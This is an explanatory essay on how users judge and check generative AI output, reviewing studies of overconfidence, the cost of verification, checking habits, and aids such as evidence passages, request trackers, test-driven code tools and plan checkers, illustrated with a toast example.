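In a test on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without, the method's best version ranked a summary that omitted the fact above one that included it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler version, corrected for its sensitivity to rewording, did so only 59% to 62% of the time. The method also requires someone to name the fact in advance, which is hard for a user who doesn't know what is missing.

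Smooth writing probably makes readers less likely to check it. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged answers to be more correct just because they appeared sooner after the question. In another, people settled for answers they were less sure of when a problem took longer to solve. Neither experiment used a language model. If the effects carry over, users would be more confident in a model's reply at first because it came quickly, and would lower their standards by the end because it was long.

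### Knowing how far to trust one's own judgement

*Metacognition* is the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that using generative AI requires a lot of it, much as managing a team does. A manager has to know what they want, divide it into tasks they can explain, and judge the work that comes back.

To judge a model's output, a user first has to know their goal well enough to put it into words. Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking, but may have to describe that tone in a prompt. They may also have to break the task into steps, such as combining their notes, cutting them to two paragraphs and then adjusting the tone. Then they need an accurate sense of how well they can evaluate the output. If it is poor, they have to work out whether the prompt was unclear, the model is bad at this kind of task or the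 attempt was unlucky, and change their approach accordingly.

Well-judged confidence has two parts. *Calibration* means that a person's overall confidence matches how often they are right. *Resolution* means that they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. An editor who is 70% sure of every verdict and judges seven drafts in ten correctly has perfect calibration but no resolution. The editor can expect three verdicts in ten to be wrong but can't tell which ones.

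The 2024 paper supports this account mainly with experiments on older decision aids, which recommend an answer instead of writing a text. In a chess experiment, players' reliance on the AI's advice was predicted by their confidence in themselves, but not by their confidence in the AI. The paper notes a lack of comparable experiments with generative AI. A later survey of 319 knowledge workers, described in *When AI performs, what remains?*, is consistent with this account, though it relied on workers' own reports of how critically they think. Workers reported more critical thinking if they had more confidence in themselves, and less if they had more confidence in the AI.

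*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how well people judge their own performance. Participants answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. In the first study, 246 people using GPT-4o answered 12.98 correctly on average and estimated 16.50. The second study added a group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

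| Second study (452 people) | Correct answers out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People overestimated their scores by almost four questions both with and without AI. Resolution, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was also nearly the same. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the chance that they had been more confident about the right one was about 62% with AI and 61% without. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, it would be 50%.

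Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, doesn't mention that the unaided group overestimated its performance just as much, and its title claims an effect that the second study didn't find. People seem to have judged the benefit of the AI fairly well. The group with GPT-4o scored 3.60 points higher than the group without it, and its estimate of its own score was 3.51 points higher than the other group's.

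People who said they knew more about the technical side of AI overestimated slightly more. The correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies, and it may partly reflect general self-confidence, because people rated their own knowledge.

A larger experiment casts doubt on a general rule about overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test and on average scored higher than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 points and the group with ordinary AI access by 0.53, where the largest possible error was 6. The differences between conditions were not significant. Whether people overestimate or underestimate their work seems to depend more on the test than on the AI.

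People can also misjudge how much the AI helped them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants overestimated the benefits of using AI on simple tasks, where it did not make them more efficient.

The tests of self-judgement all had answer keys, so they cover only correctness, the easiest of the user's three questions. A toast or a tactful email has no answer key. Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that people need an objective measure of quality to adjust their confidence, and that such measures are hard to find for much of what models write. The user with the toast gets feedback only at the party, when it is too late to change anything.

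### Whether checking is easier than producing

People often object that checking work is easier than producing it. A sudoku takes half an hour to solve and a minute to check. If most work were like that, it wouldn't matter much that users can't do the work themselves or misjudge their ability, because they could check the result.

Some work can be checked without reading all of it. For example, a *proof checker* is a program that tests whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the steps before it. A mathematician can rely on its result without following the argument, however long it is. They only have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof, matches what they meant to prove.

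A *test suite*, a set of automatic tests for a program, offers something similar when a person wrote the tests beforehand to capture what they needed. But Wang and colleagues observe that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI tool for code, so the tests usually come with the code and can reflect the same misreading, as they did for the shop's website. Users may also have a lot to read, since agents' changes tend to be longer than the reference solutions.

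Software can do some checks that people do badly. Participants in the study of criteria drift found it hard to judge by eye whether an output kept to a word limit, but a short piece of code can check this instantly.

A toast is also much easier to check than to write. Reading it aloud takes two minutes. The user will stumble over a sentence nobody would say, and will probably notice by the second paragraph that Taylor hasn't appeared. They don't need to write well to do this, because they are judging the toast much as the guests will. The user already finds the story funny, so the check is imperfect, but a friend who wasn't there that night could listen too.

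The law school questions are a harder case, because the main way to check an answer is to work through the problem. GPT-4o averaged 13.65 out of 20 on its own. Suppose people could always tell when it was wrong, and then answered those questions as well as the unaided group answered the whole test. They would have scored about 16.7:

*13.65 + (20 − 13.65) × (9.71 / 20) ≈ 16.7*.

Participants scored 13.31, slightly worse than the model alone. They estimated that they had scored 17.13, close to what they would have scored if their checking had worked. That hypothetical score is generous, because the questions the model gets wrong are probably harder for people too. Many participants also seem to have pasted in the question and accepted the answer. The result therefore shows that seeing the answer didn't lead participants to catch the errors, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't have caught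 them.

The claim breaks down most clearly for a literature review in an unfamiliar field. Checking one means verifying what is there and also looking for what isn't:

*checking = (number of claims × time per claim) + time to search the field*

*producing = time to search the field + time to write*.

Suppose a user would need 40 hours to find and read the important papers for a literature review, and another 10 to write it. A model's version makes 80 claims, and each takes six minutes to compare with its source, so the user can check them all in 8 hours. But to find out whether the review has missed an important paper or a whole school of thought, the user must also spend the 40 hours finding and reading the papers. The full check takes 48 hours, compared with 50 for doing the work by hand.

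Few people will spend 48 hours on this, so most check some of the claims and trust that the coverage is complete. Checking the claims also takes care. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research showing that models sometimes overstated the results when they summarised medical evidence. A reader can catch this by opening the cited paper, but only if they know the field well enough to see that "reduces" should have been "may reduce".

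| Output | What the user can check quickly | What remains hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with a proof checker | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program with tests | Whether it passes them | Whether the tests cover what its users need |
| Toast | Length, clumsy sentences, whose story it is | How people who weren't there will take it |
| Summary of a patient's record | Whether a given statement is in the record | Whether something important is missing |
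| Literature review in an unfamiliar field | Whether a cited paper exists | What it leaves out, and how far to believe it |

How long a check takes also depends on who does it. A researcher with years in the field has already spent the 40 hours, and might spot the missing school of thought from a glance at the reference list. A doctor who treated the patient may see at once that the summary omits the allergic reaction on the second night, while a colleague taking over the case would have to read 580 sentences to find it. Yet the people who need the summary are usually those new to the field or the case.

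## How people check output, and which aids help

A newcomer who can't judge a whole summary can still check parts of it. Most people who use generative AI say they do some checking, but what they check and how well they check it depend a good deal on the information and tools they have.

### What people say they do

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does. The researchers then asked an open-ended question about whether, why and how people check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do.

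A quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with another source, often through a search engine. Some opened the links in the answer, tried a second AI tool or asked someone who knew the subject. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. People who don't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would defeat the purpose ("I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote).

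These answers probably overstate how carefully people check. The survey had just asked respondents how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds, which may have reminded them that they ought to check. "I check" can also mean anything from rereading a reply to looking up every claim. While 669 people said they check, only 226 described comparing the output with another source. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Kelley and colleagues also point out that people who check only when something looks suspicious will miss errors that are hard to spot.

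Most of these methods test correctness. Some respondents also checked whether an answer was relevant, because the AI had misread their prompts before. But people can't use a web search to check whether a toast will please its audience.

Survey respondents also saw sample notices and could highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" drew about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes", though people who like a notice don't necessarily act on it. Several respondents wanted to know how to verify the results. Their complaint is reasonable, since most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes.

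*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking here included setting goals and improving prompts, so they probably checked the output in a smaller share of tasks.

When these workers inspected a reply, 125 of them used fairly objective criteria, such as whether code ran or a text met the client's requirements. Another 114 compared the reply with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 77 applied more subjective standards, such as whether advice was realistic for their workplace. Only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. One of the best checks of whether output fit the user's goal came from a teacher who had generated a picture for a lesson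 on hand washing. The picture contained nothing false, but she noticed that it had no soap dispensers, so she changed the prompt and got a more useful picture.

In the earlier survey, each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to evaluate the output went with about 36% higher odds. The survey can't show which caused which, and people may simply stop thinking about tasks that the AI does well.

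Workers also rated how much effort six kinds of thinking took with AI. Evaluation was harder with AI in about 16% of the tasks where it applied, compared with 4% to 5% for each of the others, such as recalling facts or combining ideas. Many workers' reasons for not checking output would remain even with a better warning. Forty-four lacked time, including a salesperson who had to meet a quota or risk losing the job, and 58 had trouble inspecting the answer, often because they didn't know the subject.

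### Reading the steps and looking at the data

In an earlier study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched people check output instead of asking them about it. They gave 22 professional analysts a set of analyses written by a language model. The analysts could read the model's explanation and code, and could open the data tables that each step produced.

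Analysts often began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. Once they noticed something odd, they turned to the data and asked whether the results made sense. They used each kind of evidence to support the other. For example, an analyst reading the code might open a table to confirm what a line did.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the need for both with an invented example. An analyst wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned, but asks how many "items" they returned. The assistant answers five. The analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer, but the analyst's colleagues, working by hand, get two because they counted different products while the assistant counted units.

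The assistant's arithmetic was right, and its steps were sensible for the way it had interpreted the analyst's question. To catch the misunderstanding from the explanation, the analyst would have to notice the word "units" and remember wanting something else. In the table of returned orders, the analyst would see two products and might wonder where the number five came from.

The participants knew that their job was to find mistakes, and they couldn't ask the model follow-up questions, so the study is better evidence of how analysts check output than of how often they would choose to. The results do suggest giving people something to look at besides the model's account of its own work.

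### The article, three passages or an explanation

Several AI services now show evidence next to their answers so that people don't have to read the whole source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of showing this evidence. They gave 162 members of the American public answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Participants judged five answers per article, such as where the study took place and what it mainly found. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the correct answers with plausible errors. In an article about Scottish grouse, for example, they changed the location to Alberta.

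One group of 54 could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a standard keyword-search method. The third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer (when judged correctly) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
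| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Both aids saved time, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because someone who accepted every answer would still be right 70% of the time. The last two rows separate the two kinds of mistake. They follow from the published averages, if exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong:

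*share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60*.

For the group with explanations, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 60%. These participants were good at accepting right answers but bad at catching wrong ones. Irons and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers separately and confirmed that the explanation group did significantly worse on them. Yet the three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

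The time people save with explanations also doesn't help them catch more wrong answers. At these speeds, a person checking for an hour with the full article would catch about 17 wrong answers and miss 6. With explanations, they would check many more answers but still catch only about 17 wrong ones and miss 25. With passages, they would catch about 26 and miss 6.

The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped, so the 40% detection rate shouldn't be generalized to every AI check. The result does show how easily a fluent justification can persuade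 people who have no access to the source.

The search for passages used the AI's answer as its query, so it tended to find text about whatever the answer mentioned. If a summary left out one of the threats to an animal, the three passages might well leave it out too. When the answer was a list or summary, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. When the answer was a single fact, such as a location, the type of aid made little difference.

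### A second model that keeps track of requests

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a whole conversation. In a long chat, a user may lose track of which requests the model has met and which it has dropped. The paper's chat program uses a separate model to keep a list of these requests and check each reply against it.

After each user message, GPT-4o works in three stages. It first *infers* what the user is asking for, classifying each item as a question, request, offer or suggestion. It then *merges* the new items into the existing list by combining similar ones, replacing those the user has contradicted and keeping the rest. Finally, it *evaluates* the chat model's reply by labelling each item as confirmed, contradicted or ignored, with a reason and supporting quotes from the reply.

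A row of small coloured symbols appears under each message, with green for confirmed, red for contradicted and yellow for ignored. Clicking a symbol opens the explanation and highlights the quoted phrases. A side panel lists all the items and shows how their status has changed. The user can also pick an item to see every reply the system has judged against it, with repeated or unusual sentences highlighted.

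Most of the items on this list, which Coscia and colleagues call goals, are closer to instructions. "Use formal language", for example, is an instruction about the text, while the user's goal might be an article that their boss will publish. Even a perfect version of OnGoal would therefore mainly show whether the model had followed the user's instructions.

To test OnGoal, the team gave 20 people, mostly students in computing fields, 15 minutes to produce a five-paragraph article of tips on travel or on hosting an event. The article had to please two imaginary bosses, each with three requirements. One boss wanted conversational language, storytelling and rich imagery, and the other wanted formal language, evidence and few figures of speech. Ten people used OnGoal, and ten used a plain chat program that listed the same six requirements but didn't evaluate the replies.

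OnGoal's users rated the work as less mentally demanding than people with plain chat did (2.7 compared with 3.9), and they rated the effort of reviewing the conversation lower (2.0 compared with 3.2). They also tried a wider range of prompting strategies. Some used the explanations to direct a request at one part of the article, while people with plain chat often repeated their first prompt.

The paper's abstract says that OnGoal's users spent less time, but the published averages for reading, evaluating the latest reply and reviewing earlier ones add up to about 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without it. Users spent less time reading with OnGoal (56.8 seconds, against 66.5) and more time on the other two activities. The program seems to have moved people's attention from reading to checking, which may be a better use of it.

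It is unclear whether OnGoal improved the articles. Its users gave the model's replies 4.5 out of 5 for meeting a requirement, compared with 4.1 in the group without it. But the system's own judge, applied to both groups' conversations, counted an average of 3.7 of the six requirements as met with OnGoal and 3.8 without it. No editor or other outside reader rated the articles. OnGoal may have helped people notice good features they would have missed, or it may have led them to rate the replies too highly.

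There are signs of the second. Some participants changed their verdict from "no" to "yes" after reading the system's explanation. Participants were more confident when they agreed with the system (4.7 out of 5) than when they disagreed (3.5). Yet they rated the accuracy of its evaluating stage at only 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for its inferring stage. One complained that the system counted some evidence as meeting a requirement and ignored similar evidence elsewhere. Another described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted".

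The requirements also conflicted, so no article could fully satisfy both bosses, and a verdict of "confirmed" depended partly on taste. The team hasn't compared OnGoal's verdicts with those of human experts. Until someone does, the list of requests is more trustworthy than the verdicts, because users can quickly check that it contains everything they asked for and then judge the text themselves.

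### Tests that say what the user meant

Tests can help establish what a program should do, as well as whether it works. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced *TiCoder*, a research tool in which the model proposes tests and the user approves or rejects them.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the example of a request for a function that accepts text containing "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't specify how many sequences are allowed. The user had only two in mind, so the function should reject "aa_bb_cc". TiCoder, the paper's tool, has the user judge this case before it shows any code, then discards the programs that accept it.

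To choose a useful question, the tool first generates several programs and several tests and runs every test on every program. It then ranks each test by how evenly it divides the programs:

*score = min(p, f) / max(p, f)*,

where *p* is the number of programs that pass the test and *f* the number that fail. If two programs pass and three fail, the score is 0.67, and the user's answer will eliminate at least two of them. If all five pass, the score is zero.

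In the user study, 15 programmers each worked on three small problems, and for each problem they had to find the single correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. One version of the assistant just showed all five. Another first asked whether two proposed tests should pass, and a third asked the programmer to supply the right output for two inputs.

| | No tests | Judge a proposed test | Supply the output |
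|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Only the gain from judging proposed tests was statistically significant, though both versions reduced the workload. Some of the benefit came from having fewer programs to read, because the researchers had chosen tests that would remove one or two bad ones. This advantage is fair because the tool is meant to remove bad programs.

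The danger is that users may answer wrongly. One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer in a proposed test approved it, but half of those who had to supply it themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a proposed test with 3 as the answer. The tool would then have discarded every correct program and kept only those with the same error. The researchers recommend letting users skip a test when they aren't sure.

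The team also tested the method on a larger scale with four models. Within five questions, the chance that the first program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. The answers to those questions came from the reference solution instead of a real user, so they were never wrong.

Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder relies on disagreement among the programs the model generates, so it can miss a misreading that they all share. A test from the user doesn't have this problem. Wang and colleagues point out that when the model writes the tests, the user has to check them as well as the code.

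They also consider such tests a poor fit for people who don't program. But a test doesn't have to be code. Before the agent started, the shop owner could have written, "A customer who ordered something in May can log in with the old password and see that order." This clarifies what "move our customers over" means, and the owner can test it in two minutes without opening a file.

### Exact checks on a plan

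Some requirements are definite enough for software to check completely. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for everyday planning problems, such as cooking several dishes for a party or fitting work, tennis and childcare into a week. A language model writes the plan, and a *model checker* (a program that examines every state a system can reach) tests the plan against the user's rules.

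The user describes the problem in ordinary language. GPT-4 extracts the rules, translates them into formal logic and then back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones or asks for another attempt. The user then sets how strict each rule is with a slider. A plan that breaks a hard rule fails. A soft rule is less likely to be included in the check, and a plan that breaks one can still pass, with a warning. If the plan fails, the tool sends the list of broken rules to both the user and the model, which gets up to three attempts.

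Twelve people tried the full tool and three reduced versions. They rated the full tool significantly higher than a plain language model for perceived performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Removing the step where users confirm the rules lowered all three ratings, even with the model checker still running. Five people gave up on that version after one or two attempts because they could see the rules were wrong but couldn't correct them. The sliders were useful for a weekly schedule, where some commitments can move, but four people couldn't tell what a setting such as 70% would do.

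The study measured what people thought of the plans and didn't count how many were correct. The distinction is important because the exact check comes after several inexact steps. GPT-4 translates both the rules and the plan, and an error in either can get past the model checker. The paper's own table of sample rules contains a possible case. It translates "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" as

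*G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty*.

*G* means "at every point" and *F* means "at some point in the future". The formula is apparently meant to require that the party follow once Wednesday at six arrives. It sets no deadline, so a plan that held the party on Thursday could pass. The user would have no reason to object, because they see the rule in English.

Users can guard against this by testing a rule with a plan that breaks it. Before relying on the checker, they could give it a plan with the party on Thursday and see whether it reports a violation. If it doesn't, the rule needs rewriting.

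### Five checks for Taylor's toast

None of these tools would do much for a toast, but a user can borrow from them by turning the goal into a few definite checks before reading the draft. The goal is that the guests enjoy the speech and Taylor feels appreciated. Five checks might be:

1. Taylor appears in the first three sentences and does most of what happens in the story.
2. A friend who wasn't there that night can retell the story after hearing it once.
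3. Every detail about the flood matches what the user remembers.
4. Nothing suggests that Taylor is glad to stop working, whatever words it uses.
5. Reading it aloud takes between a minute and a half and two and a half minutes.

Each check comes with a way to carry it out: underlining Taylor's name, asking a friend, going through the details one by one, looking for cheerful lines about the future, and using a stopwatch. Writing the list also improves the request. The first check would probably have led the user to tell the model that Taylor is the story's hero, which the earlier prompt didn't specify.

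The table estimates how much the list helps over 100 such drafts, using rates invented for illustration. A quick read means reading the draft once on screen. The targeted check includes a quick read, so both have the same chance of catching a fault that isn't on the list, such as a joke that would embarrass someone in the room.

| Fault | Drafts with the fault, out of 100 | Caught by a quick read | Caught by a targeted check | Left after a quick read | Left after a targeted check |
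|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor hardly figures in the story | 30 | 40% | 90% | 18 | 3 |
| An outsider can't follow it | 30 | 20% | 70% | 24 | 9 |
| A detail is wrong or invented | 40 | 50% | 90% | 20 | 4 |
| A line celebrates the end of work | 20 | 60% | 95% | 8 | 1 |
| The length is well off | 50 | 20% | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| Something not on the list | 60 | 30% | 30% | 42 | 42 |
| **Total** | **230** | | | **152** | **59** |

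Each number in the last two columns is

*drafts with the fault × (1 − detection rate)*.

The quick read leaves about two-thirds of the faults, and the targeted check leaves about a quarter. If faults occur and go undetected independently of one another, about 16 of the 100 toasts would have no faults after a quick read, and 49 would have none after a targeted check. Checking against the list catches nearly all the faults on it, so 42 of the 59 faults that remain after the targeted check are ones the user didn't think of.

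Asking a model to go through the list could undo much of this gain. If the user asked it to explain how the toast passes each check, and caught only 40% of the faults, as participants who read explanations of AI answers did, 102 of the 170 listed faults would remain. That is only slightly fewer than the 110 left by a quick read. The 40% rate comes from a very different task, but it would still be safer to ask the model to quote the sentences in which Taylor does something, which the user can then count, than to ask whether Taylor is prominent enough.

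Because of criteria drift, the list will change once the user reads the first draft, and this is fine. A user who reads the draft and realises that a joke would embarrass Taylor's manager should add a sixth check. Users should be more wary of dropping a check, but with a written list they can at least see that they have lowered the standard.

The targeted check might take ten minutes and a favour from a friend. That is reasonable for a speech to a full room but excessive for a birthday message. With less time, the user should start with the faults that are both common and easy to miss. In this table, those are the length and whether an outsider can follow the story. Reading the toast aloud to one person who wasn't there tests both.
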